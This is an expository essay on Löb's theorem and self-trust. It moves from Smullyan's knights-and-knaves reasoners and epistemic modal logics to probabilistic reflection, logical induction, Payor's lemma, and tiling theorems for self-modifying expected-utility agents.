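The logician Raymond Smullyan worked out this translation in a conference paper, *Logicians who reason about themselves* (1986), and in his puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1987). He sorted reasoners into types by how much they know about their own reasoning. Each type in the table has the abilities of all the types above it.

| Type | What the reasoner can do | Counterpart in Löb's proof |
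|---|---|---|
| 1 | believes every tautology, and believes ψ whenever she believes φ and φ → ψ | ordinary logic |
| 2 | believes that if she believes φ and φ → ψ, she will believe ψ | D2 |
| 3 | whenever she believes φ, believes that she believes it | D1 |
| 4 | believes that if she believes φ, she will believe that she believes it | D3 |

The list stops at type 4 because a reasoner of type 4 already knows that she is of type 4. She can prove about herself anything we can prove by propositional logic about all such reasoners.

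Smullyan calls a reasoner reflexive if for every sentence φ there is a sentence L such that she believes L ↔ (BL → φ). A reflexive reasoner of type 4 has everything that Löb's proof uses. She is therefore modest in Smullyan's sense, meaning she believes Bφ → φ only when she believes φ. A conceited reasoner believes Bφ → φ for every φ, so a reflexive reasoner of type 4 who is conceited believes every sentence, including contradictions.

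If a modest reasoner is consistent, she never believes that she is. Her consistency amounts to B⊥ → ⊥, and if she believed that, her modesty would require her to believe ⊥ too. If she is also stable, meaning that she believes φ whenever she believes that she believes φ, then she never believes that she is inconsistent either, since she would have to believe ⊥ as well, so she can never settle the question, as described in *Forever Undecided*.

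### A puzzle about knights and knaves

On an island, every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A reasoner of type 1 who accepts these rules meets a native who tells her, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Let k be the sentence "the native is a knight". He is a knight exactly when his statement is true, so she believes k ↔ ¬Bk.

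Suppose she also trusts her own judgement of him, so that she believes Bk → k. She can now reason: "If he is a knave, his statement is false, so I will believe that he is a knight. But if I believe it, it is true. So if he is a knave, he is a knight, which is impossible. Therefore he is a knight." She now believes k, and she needed to trust her judgement only about k to reach that belief. If the rules of the island hold, she is wrong, because the native said she would never believe it and she now does.

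Knights tell the truth, so she also concludes that she does not believe he is a knight. Smullyan calls a reasoner peculiar if she believes something and also believes that she doesn't believe it. A peculiar reasoner of type 1 may still be consistent, because she may not notice what she believes. A reasoner of type 3 does notice, so she believes both Bk and ¬Bk.

A reasoner with much less self-confidence can run into the same trouble. One example is a reasoner of type 1 who believes Bφ → Bψ whenever she believes φ → ψ. She assumes that she is never peculiar, but not that any of her beliefs are correct. When the native says that she will never believe he is a knight, she reasons that if she came to believe he was one, she would also believe his statement, and so would be peculiar. Since she assumes she is never peculiar, she concludes that she will never believe he is a knight. That makes his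 statement true, so she believes he is a knight, and she is now peculiar. Smullyan doubts that a real person could be peculiar, and he considers it perfectly reasonable to assume that one isn't.

In both versions, the reasoner talks herself into a belief about the native. Löb's theorem is about any sentence whatever, and to get its full strength the native has to say something else to a reasoner of type 4. Suppose a student believes that if she believes she will pass tomorrow's exam, she will pass. The native tells her, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, you will pass." She reasons as follows:

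"Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he said. I will also believe that I believe he is a knight, and from these two beliefs I will conclude that I will pass. If I believe I will pass, I will pass. So if I come to believe that he is a knight, I will pass. That is what he said, so he is a knight. Now I believe he is a knight, so I will pass."

These are the steps of Löb's proof, with k in place of L. The student's confidence may even help her in an exam. But the same steps would also convince her of the Riemann hypothesis without any mathematical evidence, and her confidence cannot affect whether it is true.

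A visitor to the island can easily avoid the problem by taking Smullyan's advice to stop believing the island's rules, because k ↔ ¬Bk then no longer follows from the native's remark. Smullyan points out that mathematical systems do not have this option. In PA, the diagonal lemma supplies the sentence without a native's remark.

### Thomason's theorem

A believer who accepts some arithmetic faces the same limit as PA. *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* summarises a theorem to this effect that Richmond Thomason published in 1980. In Thomason's theorem, belief is a predicate of sentences, as □ is in PA. The arithmetic is Robinson's, which is PA without induction. It is too weak to prove x + y = y + x for all numbers, but it is strong enough for the diagonal lemma.

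Thomason's ideal believer accepts every logical consequence of her beliefs. When she believes φ, she also believes that she believes it, and for every φ she believes that if she believes φ, then φ. The last condition has some appeal, since doubting it would mean taking seriously the thought "I believe that it is raining, but it isn't". If she also accepts Robinson's arithmetic, a small part of the theory of addition and multiplication, she believes k ↔ ¬Bk for some sentence k, and the reasoning from the island leads her to believe both Bk and ¬Bk. So if her beliefs are consistent, she cannot accept Robinson's arithmetic. Since nobody will give up addition and multiplication, the condition to drop is presumably her blanket confidence in her own beliefs.

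### The standard logics of knowledge and belief

Most formal work on knowledge and belief uses one of three modal logics. In S4 and S5, Kφ means "the agent knows φ", and in KD45, Bφ means "the agent believes φ".

| Logic | Knowledge or belief is | The agent is aware of |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | true: Kφ → φ | what she knows: Kφ → KKφ |
| S5 | true: Kφ → φ | what she knows, and what she does not know: ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ |
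| KD45 | consistent: ¬(Bφ ∧ B¬φ) | what she believes, and what she does not believe: ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ |

In all three logics, the agent knows or believes every theorem of the logic (D1) and every consequence of what she knows or believes (D2). D3 is the principle Kφ → KKφ, or Bφ → BBφ for belief, which philosophers call positive introspection. Jaakko Hintikka, who proposed S4 as a logic of knowledge, made positive introspection more plausible by reading Kφ as "the agent could come to know φ on the basis of what she knows now". S5 adds negative introspection, which is harder to defend for people because they are often unaware of what they don't know.

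Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that S4, S5 and KD45 all become inconsistent once they include self-referential sentences, because with L available they meet every condition of Löb's theorem. In S4 and S5, the self-trust schema Kφ → φ is an axiom, so the agent knows every instance of it. By Löb's theorem she then knows every φ, and since knowledge is true, every φ holds. KD45 allows false beliefs and does not have the schema as an axiom. But ¬B⊥ is a theorem, so the agent believes it, and it is equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥. Löb's theorem then gives B⊥, which contradicts ¬B⊥. The KD45 argument is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applied to an agent who believes in her own consistency.

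The logics are consistent as they stand because they have no counterpart of the diagonal lemma. Ahrenbach replies that a logic without self-referential sentences cannot describe human-like agents, since people have no trouble understanding "If I know that this sentence is true, then 1+1=2", which is a fair point about human language. He also argues that many of these logics already contain self-reference through common knowledge. A fact φ is common knowledge in a group if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Logicians express this with a sentence C equivalent to "φ, and everybody knows C".

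But C does not cause the problem that L does. Knowing C helps make C true, whereas knowing L makes L harder to satisfy, because L then requires φ. Logicians can add sentences like C to S5 without contradiction, so the use of common knowledge does not show that a logic contains sentences like L.

Ahrenbach's general point is older. Montague's theorem derives a contradiction from a predicate that obeys D1 and the self-trust schema. This had led many researchers to represent knowledge with an operator instead, a symbol attached to a sentence like "not". Perlis (1986), in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*, showed that operators are no safer from contradiction than predicates once the language has self-reference, and that consistent treatments with predicates are possible. Laan (2025), in *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics*, finds that philosophers still pay relatively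 little attention to the predicate approach because of Montague's paradox, and argues that this is unwarranted.

A second paper by Perlis, *Languages with Self Reference II* (1988), distinguishes a theory that represents an agent's own reasoning from an observer's theory about the agent's conclusions. An observer can consistently assert that everything the agent believes is true, just as set theory proves that every theorem of PA is true. The problem arises when the agent also believes the observer's theory. This happens in S4, S5 and KD45 because D1 makes the agent know or believe all their theorems.

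### Two replacement logics

Ahrenbach proposes two logics for agents who can reason about self-referential sentences. Both keep D1 and D2, along with the principles that whatever an agent knows is true, that her beliefs are consistent and that she believes whatever she knows. Both replace positive and negative introspection with an axiom that links belief to possible knowledge. In the stronger logic, an agent who believes φ does not believe that she fails to know φ. In the weaker one, she does not *know* that she fails to know φ. Ahrenbach rejects an even stronger axiom, that an agent who believes φ believes that she knows φ, because positive introspection for belief would follow.

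The drawback is that an agent may know something without knowing that she knows it, or believe something without believing that she does. This matters little for a model of human beings. Ahrenbach considers the alternatives worse. Without the axiom Kφ → φ, an agent could know falsehoods, which he says goes against the entire history of Western philosophy. If belief could be inconsistent, the logic would only describe how people think, not set a standard for how they should.

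He then uses small models to show that Löb's theorem cannot be derived for belief in the stronger logic, so it cannot be derived in the weaker one either. But the logics are not safe for the agents he has in mind, because knowledge still obeys D1 and the truth axiom, Kφ → φ. Montague's argument needs only these two principles and a sentence N equivalent to ¬KN. Adding the self-referential sentences that motivated the logics therefore makes the knowledge part of each one inconsistent. To avoid this, Ahrenbach would also have to weaken D1 or the truth axiom.

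Belief alone can avoid contradiction without positive introspection (D3). For example, suppose an agent believes at each moment exactly what was true a moment earlier, including what was true of her own beliefs. She draws all logical consequences and never believes a contradiction, but she changes her mind at every moment about the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". D3 fails because her beliefs about her own beliefs are always one moment out of date.

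### Ideal believers and real ones

Löb's theorem applies literally to a reflexive reasoner of type 4, because she meets its conditions, just as PA does.

No person is such a reasoner. Smullyan calls even type 1 reasoners highly idealised, because there are infinitely many tautologies and believing all of them would take something like immortality. People also forget their conclusions, fail to combine their beliefs, and misjudge what they believe, as when someone sincerely denies a prejudice that shows in her behaviour. Any of these failures can break a step of Löb's proof, and the proof then gives no reason to think the person will reach its conclusion.

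But the proof uses only a few instances of each condition. The student who met the native did not need to be immortal, because the argument took only about ten easy inferences. Anyone who accepts the same premises and draws the same inferences will reach the same conclusion, even if she is forgetful about everything else.

Unlike PA, she can take back something she has accepted. If she noticed that a stranger's remark had convinced her that she would pass an exam, she would probably start to doubt the stranger or her own confidence. Smullyan expects that he and his readers would doubt the rules of the island if they reached a contradiction. Löb's theorem rules out certain combinations of beliefs for an agent who draws all the consequences, but it does not determine which belief a person will abandon when she sees those consequences.

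Some imperfect believers may face an inconsistency theorem, although Löb's proof does not apply to them. The paper that summarises Thomason's theorem also presents a similar one for belief that need not be deductively closed or ideal in any other way. A correction in its abstract reports technical mistakes in four lemmas and one theorem and refers readers to an erratum, so the claim deserves some caution and depends on whether the corrected version holds.

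### The argument from human self-trust

People routinely rely on conclusions they have not yet reached. An engineer who will inspect a bridge tomorrow believes today that if she concludes that it is safe, it is safe, though she has no opinion yet on whether it is. A modest reasoner could not believe this without already believing that the bridge is safe. Critics of research on the Löbian obstacle take such cases to show that the obstacle is unimportant. In their view, Löb's theorem never constrains human reasoning, because people predict their own behaviour from experience rather than by logical deduction, and a machine could do the same.

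In their 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concluded instead from the human case that if people have a way round the obstacle, it should be possible to give it to a machine. The human example is therefore a reason to expect a solution, but it doesn't provide one, because nobody has written down the reasoning by which people trust their future judgement in a form that a machine could use.

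The engineer's case suggests a partial answer. She trusts beliefs she forms by inspecting bridges. By Löb's argument, she could conclude that the bridge is safe by using a self-referential sentence, without leaving her desk, but she never meant to trust beliefs formed that way. Let Iφ mean "I believe φ as a result of inspection". She can accept Iφ → φ for every claim about the bridge, and Löb's proof fails for I at D1, because proving a sentence is not a form of inspection. A machine could restrict its trust in the same way, for example to its own measurements. But this does not solve the tiling agent's problem, because its successor will reach conclusions by the same sort of general reasoning as the parent.

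Human self-trust is also less than certain, which matters more the more often an agent relies on it. The engineer would admit that she is occasionally wrong. Suppose an agent changes its own code a billion times, and any faulty change permanently corrupts its goals. If the faults are independent, a 90% chance of avoiding all of them requires a failure rate of about one in ten billion per change. Defenders of the research doubt that ordinary judgement can be that reliable, given how badly people predict what they will do when angry or frightened. They expect an agent with only human methods either to go wrong or to give up most of the changes.

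Critics answer that the agent can limit itself to changes that are easy to verify. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property, but software engineers already prove such properties for many particular programs by writing them with verification in mind. This is a good answer for changes whose effects the agent can check beforehand, like the successor that adds and multiplies its two numbers before writing them, but it does not help an agent that has to rely on reasoning its successor has yet to do.

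We also cannot learn much about such an agent from everyday experience. People who successfully rely on their future selves have brains that change slowly and that they cannot rewrite, and other people notice many of their mistakes.

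## Probabilistic belief and trust in one's own later estimates

An engineer who has inspected a bridge usually has some degree of confidence that it is safe, which a probability describes better than a list of accepted sentences does. Let P(φ) be the probability an agent gives to the sentence φ. Whether Löb's theorem applies to the agent depends on which of its probabilities count as belief.

### Threshold belief

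Under the simplest rule, threshold belief, an agent believes φ when P(φ) ≥ p, where p is a fixed number. For p = 0.9, Bφ is the sentence "P(φ) ≥ 0.9" in the language of the agent's theory T. If the agent gives probability 1 to everything T proves, and T can verify this in each case, then B satisfies D1.

B does not satisfy D2. Suppose the engineer gives 0.9 to "the bridge passed the load test" and 0.9 to "if it passed, it is safe". Her probabilities might be 0.8 that the bridge passed and is safe, 0.1 that it passed and is unsafe, and 0.1 that it failed and is unsafe. Both premises then have probability 0.9, but "the bridge is safe" has only 0.8. In general, the laws of probability guarantee only that

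P(ψ) ≥ P(φ) + P(φ → ψ) − 1.

Each further uncertain premise lowers the guarantee. A conclusion that depends on ten premises with probability 0.9 each may have probability 0.

Löb's proof uses D2 twice. The first use loses no probability, because it starts from L → (BL → φ), which is a theorem and so has probability 1. The second use combines BL → φ with BL. Each of these may have a probability of only 0.9, so line 7 of the proof becomes "if P(L) ≥ 0.9, then P(φ) ≥ 0.8". The theorem's assumption, "if P(φ) ≥ 0.9, then φ", does not apply to a sentence with probability 0.8, so the proof cannot continue.

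If the agent were always certain of what it believes, BL would have probability 1 and the loss would disappear. But T cannot consistently contain the principle that if P(φ) ≥ 0.9, then P(Bφ) = 1. Let χ be a diagonal sentence equivalent to "P(χ) < 0.9". If P(χ) ≥ 0.9, the principle makes the agent certain that P(χ) ≥ 0.9, and therefore certain that χ is false, so P(χ) = 0, a contradiction. This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves that P(χ) < 0.9, which is equivalent to χ. By D1, T also proves that P(χ) ≥ 0.9, so T is inconsistent. To escape Löb's theorem, the agent must therefore have some uncertainty about its own probabilities, and D2 must fail.

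### Trusting a belief about x without believing x

Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. As Demski and colleagues point out, he did not show that probabilistic agents approve successors of their own design.

Demski explains the difference in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025). For a theory like PA, trust and belief coincide, because the theory proves □x → x exactly when it proves x. A probabilistic agent can think its belief about x is very probably very accurate while giving x a low probability. For example, a seismologist may give an earthquake tomorrow a probability of 0.001 and be confident that this is a good estimate.

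The conditional Bx → x is true whenever Bx is false. If the seismologist is almost sure that her probability for an earthquake is below 0.9, she should also be almost sure of "if I believe there will be an earthquake, there will be one". PA cannot reach self-trust this way, because a proof in PA of ¬□x for even one sentence x would also be a proof of PA's consistency.

Self-trust for every sentence at once is still impossible. By Montague's theorem, no consistent T that satisfies D1 for B proves "if P(φ) ≥ 0.9, then φ" for every φ. A sensible agent would not want this schema anyway, since it should expect about one in ten of the sentences to which it gives 0.9 to be false. A better form of trust is about estimates:

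P_today(φ | P_tomorrow(φ) = 0.9) = 0.9.

The vertical bar means "given that". An agent with this property would adopt tomorrow's estimate today if it knew what that estimate would be. It doesn't have to believe φ now, and it allows a one-in-ten chance that tomorrow's estimate is wrong.

### Certainty

With a threshold of 1, D2 holds again, because if φ and φ → ψ both have probability 1, then ψ does too. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) studies a system called RKf, which combines arithmetic with the laws of probability and allows sentences about their own probabilities. One of its rules gives probability 1 to everything the system proves, so "has probability 1" satisfies both D1 and D2 in RKf.

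D3 would require that an agent who is certain of φ is also certain that she is certain of it. Cieśliński and colleagues show that RKf becomes inconsistent if this principle is added as an axiom. Their proof uses a sentence equivalent to "this sentence does not have probability 1". The argument against the belief logic KD45 also shows the inconsistency, because the laws of probability let the system prove that ⊥ does not have probability 1.

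The problem arises when we take as an axiom that an agent who is certain of φ is certain that she is certain of φ, because the agent is then certain of this principle too. The result still allows an agent to be certain of all her certainties, as long as she can't prove that she is. The converse principle, that an agent who is certain that she is certain of φ is certain of φ, can be added without contradiction. Cieśliński and colleagues reject the principle that whatever has probability 1 is true. It seems natural to give probability 1 to simple observations, although the world could have been otherwise.

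No consistent system S that extends RKf can prove even the cautious general statement "if S proves φ, then φ has probability 1". S proves that 0=1 has probability 0, so the general statement would let S prove that it does not prove 0=1. S would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent S. The rule in RKf avoids this because it applies only to proofs that someone has actually produced. Cieśliński and colleagues leave open whether a consistent extension S can prove that, whenever "S proves φ" has a probability above 0, the conditional probability of φ given that S proves φ is 1.

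### A probability function that describes itself

An agent that reasons about its own reliability needs accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász investigated how accurate those beliefs can be. MIRI released a draft of their paper with *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), and Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* introduced the work as a new approach to the Löbian obstacle.

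Their probability function P has to be coherent, which means that it corresponds to some way of distributing probability over the models of T, the structures in which T's axioms are true. P(φ) is the total probability of the models in which φ is true, so every theorem of T has probability 1. The language also contains a symbol for P. One would like the agent to know exactly which statements about P are true, so that for all rational numbers a and b,

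a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why no coherent P satisfies this requirement. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) < 1, the agent is certain that P(G) < 1, so it is certain of G, which means P(G) = 1. If P(G) = 1, the agent is certain of G and therefore certain that P(G) < 1, so by the other half of the requirement P(G) is below 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

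Christiano and his co-authors therefore kept only one direction, which they call the reflection principle:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The interval is open, so it excludes its endpoints a and b. If P(φ) = 0.7, the agent is certain that P(φ) lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. The agent knows the value to any finite precision, but the principle does not make the agent certain that the value is exactly 0.7.

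Their consistency theorem states that for every consistent T of the appropriate kind, some coherent P gives probability 1 to T and satisfies the reflection principle. To prove it, they start with all the coherent functions that give T probability 1. To each such function P′, they assign the set of those functions that are certain of every true interval statement about P′. A fixed-point theorem from topology then guarantees that some P belongs to the set assigned to P itself, which means that P is certain of every true interval statement about its own values.

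Such a P must give G probability 1. If P(G) were below 1, the reflection principle would make the agent certain that P(G) < 1, and so certain of G, which contradicts P(G) being below 1. Since P(G) is 1, G is false, even though the agent is certain of it. This is consistent because the reflection principle makes the agent certain only that P(G) is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on. The agent can still suppose that P(G) falls short of 1 by an infinitesimal, a positive amount smaller than every ordinary fraction. Similarly, a sentence equivalent to "my probability is below 0.8" must get probability exactly 0.8. A lower value would make the agent certain that the sentence is true, and a higher value would make it certain that the sentence is false, so either would contradict the value assigned.

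The agent still cannot be certain that the reflection principle holds in general. It is certain of G, so it is certain that P(G) < 1. If it were also certain of the principle, it could reason as follows: "Some rational number b lies between P(G) and 1. By the principle, I am certain that P(G) < b, so I am certain of G, and P(G) = 1." This contradicts P(G) < 1. Besides the principle, the reasoning uses only elementary laws of probability. An agent with such a P has accurate beliefs about each of its probabilities, but cannot be certain that these beliefs are accurate in general. The theorem proves only that P exists, and no computer program can calculate it.

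### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and describes it in terms of a market. A share in φ pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Pₙ(φ), the probability of φ on day n, is the price of a share on that day. A separate process slowly lists the theorems of T, and a theorem's price is supposed to rise before the process lists it.

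The usual argument for the laws of probability is that an agent who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who knows one more mathematical fact than the agent can also arrange such bets, so avoiding them all would require knowing every logical consequence. Garrabrant and colleagues use a weaker condition, defining a logical inductor as any sequence of prices against which no polynomial-time trading strategy can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is polynomial-time if a computer can work out its trades for day n in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of n.

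Many kinds of good reasoning follow from it. For example, suppose a computer can easily list a sequence of sentences that T proves, although the proofs are very long. If the prices of these sentences stayed well below one dollar, a trader could buy a share in each and collect the difference whenever a proof appeared. The price of the nth sentence on day n must therefore approach one dollar as n grows, often long before the proof is found.

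The same mechanism handles self-reference. Let χₙ be a sentence equivalent to "Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.8". Traders buy a share in χₙ if its price on day n is going to be clearly below 80 cents, because the share will then pay a dollar, and sell it if the price is going to be clearly above 80 cents, because it will then pay nothing. As n grows, the price approaches 80 cents and stays so close that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

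A logical inductor also learns to trust that the theory it works in is consistent, at least for proofs of bounded length. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor for PA assigns a probability on day n to the statement "no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols", and this probability approaches 1 as n grows. An algorithm that assumed every theory to be consistent until refuted would do as well here. But a logical inductor also learns to reject inconsistent theories that a computer can easily list, even if their shortest contradictions are very long.

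PA neither proves nor refutes the general statement that PA is consistent, however, and a logical inductor's probability for such a sentence converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. So even when degrees of confidence replace proof, establishing every particular case does not establish the general statement, which is the same gap that limits what PA can prove about its own proofs.

The self-trust theorem is about the agent's own later prices. Let f(n) be a day later than n, let φₙ be a sentence that a computer can easily write down on day n, and let pₙ be a probability. Then

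Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Iₙ) ≳ₙ pₙ · Eₙ(Iₙ), where Iₙ = Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ).

Eₙ is the agent's expectation on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Iₙ is a soft test of whether the later probability exceeds pₙ. It is 0 if that probability is at most pₙ, 1 if it exceeds pₙ by at least a small margin δₙ, and rises in a straight line in between. The sign ≳ₙ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right side shrinks to zero as n grows. If Eₙ(Iₙ) does not itself shrink to zero, one can divide by it and read the result as

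Pₙ(φₙ | P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ) ≳ₙ pₙ.

In words, if the agent supposes that it will later give φₙ a probability above 0.9, it now gives φₙ a probability of at least about 0.9. Without that supposition, it need not give φₙ a high probability. The agent can therefore defer to conclusions it has not yet reached, which is what the tiling agents needed to do with their successors' proofs.

The test has to be soft because of sentences like "my probability for this sentence on day f(n) will be below 0.8". If that probability will be even slightly above 0.8, the sentence is false, so today's probability for it, conditional on that, should be 0. With a fixed margin of 0.01, this case has little effect for large n, because the later probability is too close to 0.8 to pass the test by much.

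A related theorem states that the agent's current probability for φ approximately equals its expected later probability. If the agent expected further thought to raise that probability on average, it should raise it now.

All these results are asymptotic. A logical inductor would still be one if every price on day 23 were set to zero, because changes on finitely many days don't affect whether a sequence meets the definition. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the particular day on which an agent must decide whether to build a successor. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their bounds on how quickly the properties appear are poor, and they call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and does not choose which questions to work on. The self-trust result also applies only to later stages of the same algorithm, so a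 successor of another design would need its own argument. Systems such as language models are trained rather than derived from a criterion, so their calibration has to be measured.

Heuristic estimators might also have this sort of self-trust, though this is tentative. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu introduced them in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess that further arguments can change. It treats two quantities as independent unless an argument shows a connection between them. To trust its later estimates, it would only have to treat them as its best guesses given more arguments, not as true. The paper lists properties that a good estimator should have, but no estimator known at the time had all of them.

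### Payor's lemma

Losing Löb's theorem removes the basis for cooperation between two FairBots. Payor's lemma, which Critch has written about as another basis for such cooperation, is easier to carry over to probabilities. The lemma is that if T ⊢ B(Bx → x) → x, then T ⊢ x. B can be provability or any kind of belief that meets the two conditions used in the proof.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
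| 1 | x → (Bx → x) | tautology |
| 2 | Bx → B(Bx → x) | line 1 and weak distributivity |
| 3 | Bx → x | line 2 and the assumption |
| 4 | B(Bx → x) | line 3 and D1 |
| 5 | x | line 4 and the assumption |

Weak distributivity is the rule that if T ⊢ φ → ψ, then T ⊢ Bφ → Bψ. It requires T to prove φ → ψ, whereas D2 also covers cases where the agent merely believes it. This restriction removes the loss for threshold belief, because if φ → ψ is a theorem, then P(ψ) ≥ P(φ), so ψ reaches any threshold that φ reaches. The proof uses neither D3 nor a diagonal sentence.

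The lemma supports cooperation among agents with different thresholds. Kumar (2023) shows this for three agents in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*. Let E be "all three cooperate", and let B stand for belief at the highest of their thresholds. Each agent cooperates if it believes BE → E at its own threshold. If B(BE → E) holds, the probability of BE → E is high enough for all three, so they all cooperate. This gives B(BE → E) → E, which is the lemma's assumption, so T proves E.

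Demski had proposed the probabilistic version of Payor's lemma in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* but did not settle whether his axioms for P were acceptable. The proof needs two axioms, that theorems have probability 1 and that P(φ) ≤ P(ψ) whenever φ → ψ is a theorem. These are consistent, but only trivially, because giving every sentence probability 1 satisfies them. He wanted to add that refutable sentences have probability 0 and that P(φ) + P(ψ) = P(φ ∨ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ψ), but he did not know whether all four axioms were consistent together.

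Kumar tried to answer this with the probability function that Christiano and his co-authors proved exists. His argument assumes that P(φ) = 1 exactly when T proves φ. Demski objected that this is false, because the sentence G, equivalent to "P(G) < 1", has probability 1 but is neither true nor provable. Kumar later added a note saying that his post's framing was somewhat confused, but that he stands by some of its core intuitions.

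The axioms of the system RKf yield all four of Demski's conditions, and Cieśliński and colleagues prove a stronger system consistent. Payor's lemma therefore holds for threshold belief in at least one consistent system of self-referential probability. The consistency proof does not produce sensible probabilities for an agent to use, so it does not show that realistic agents would cooperate in this way.

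A commenter on Kumar's post considered agents that cooperate only with some probability when their condition holds. The lemma then shows only that T proves "E has a probability above w" for some possibly small number w. Demski pointed out that such a proof is less closely tied to what the agents do than a proof of E, because it is informative only if their probabilities are good. He still hopes that Payor's lemma can make cooperation sturdier than it is through Löb's theorem, where it can depend on which of two proof systems an agent uses, even if everyone involved thinks both are very probably sound.

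### Agents that maximise expected utility

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already tried to extend their tiling agents to probabilities, but they call the extension "very crude" in their abstract, reproduced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Demski and colleagues define trust differently, saying that one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. An agent that compares expected utilities (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) can meet this definition without proving that the other agent's actions are safe.

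Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its present observation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. An agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average, so an agent that would refuse has a reason to modify itself beforehand. An updateless agent would already pay on heads, so it has no such reason.

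Their simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1, a version that chooses a whole policy at once, with an action for every possible observation. The theorem assumes that a policy's value depends only on how the agent ends up behaving, not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. Every policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent has already made all its decisions, so it has no later ones to trust, and the result does not satisfy the Vingean principle.

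UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, so it can coordinate badly with itself. Suppose the agent chooses between a red and a green button twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red, even though it would earn more by modifying itself to press green both times. Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer to modify itself if there are no such coordination failures. They consider this unsatisfying, since the agent trusts itself only because they assumed that it judges its own decisions to be good.

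Their main theorem has a UDT 1.0 agent reason about its own decision rule. It needs five assumptions.

| Assumption | Content |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each self-modification fixes the agent's action for exactly one other observation and cannot force another self-modification. |
| Fine-grained fairness | Modifying itself is worth exactly as much as a harmless imitation of the same act together with the forced action. |
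| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects at least as much from "whichever later action is best in combination" as it would if it knew which action that was. |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself is also best in combination with its present choice. |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, without knowing which actions this will produce. |

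Fine-grained fairness implies that the agent values modifying itself no more than the best available combination of an ordinary action now and an action later. Faith in joint argmax implies that the agent expects at least this much value if the later action is described only as "the best one". The last two assumptions imply that its later self will choose that action anyway. The agent therefore gains nothing by forcing the later action, so it does not strictly prefer any self-modification, though it may be indifferent.

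The agent never has to predict its individual later actions, so the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle. It also avoids the Löbian obstacle, because the argument doesn't require a proof that later beliefs are true. But the theorem assumes that the agent has faith in joint argmax, and this assumption fills much of the role that the self-trust schema filled for the proof-based agents. Demski and colleagues call the assumption rather strong and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They also present their results as mathematical sketches.

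Demski and colleagues would like to base a more realistic theorem on logical induction, which allows an agent to be uncertain about its own calculations. But an updateless agent judges its actions by its early beliefs, and a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything. The agent's policy would also have to cover all its possible states of belief, but a sentence describing a complete state is far longer than any sentence the agent has assigned a probability so far. They propose further conditions to fix these problems and conjecture that these would lead to a tiling theorem.

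Demski says he lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look much less suspicious. He also thinks that maximising expected value describes agents better than a requirement to prove every action safe. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system, show that they tile under the most reasonable assumptions possible, and check what happens when those assumptions are only approximately true. These are good reasons to change the question, but the five assumptions above show that much of the new question is still open. Demski expects reasoning like Löb's to remain important for cooperation, where he hopes Payor's lemma can replace Löb's theorem.

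### Knowing all logical consequences

Ordinary probability theory assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If φ implies ψ, then P(φ) ≤ P(ψ). Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then 1+1=2 implies that the digit is a 7, so the agent has to be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1+1=2, even if nobody has calculated the digit.

D2 fails for threshold belief with or without this assumption. Even the guarantee of 0.8 in the bridge example holds only if the engineer's probabilities are perfectly consistent with each other. If she has not noticed that her two premises imply that the bridge is safe, she may give that conclusion any probability.

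Agents that know all the logical consequences of their beliefs can also trust their later estimates more easily. If they learn only by observation and know that they will update correctly, the laws of probability imply that they should defer to their later selves. But such an agent learns nothing new about mathematics by thinking longer, so it never has to decide whether to trust the result of more thinking. A parent that builds a successor to work out what it has not worked out itself does have to decide this. The self-trust theorem of logical induction covers this case, but it holds only in the long run.

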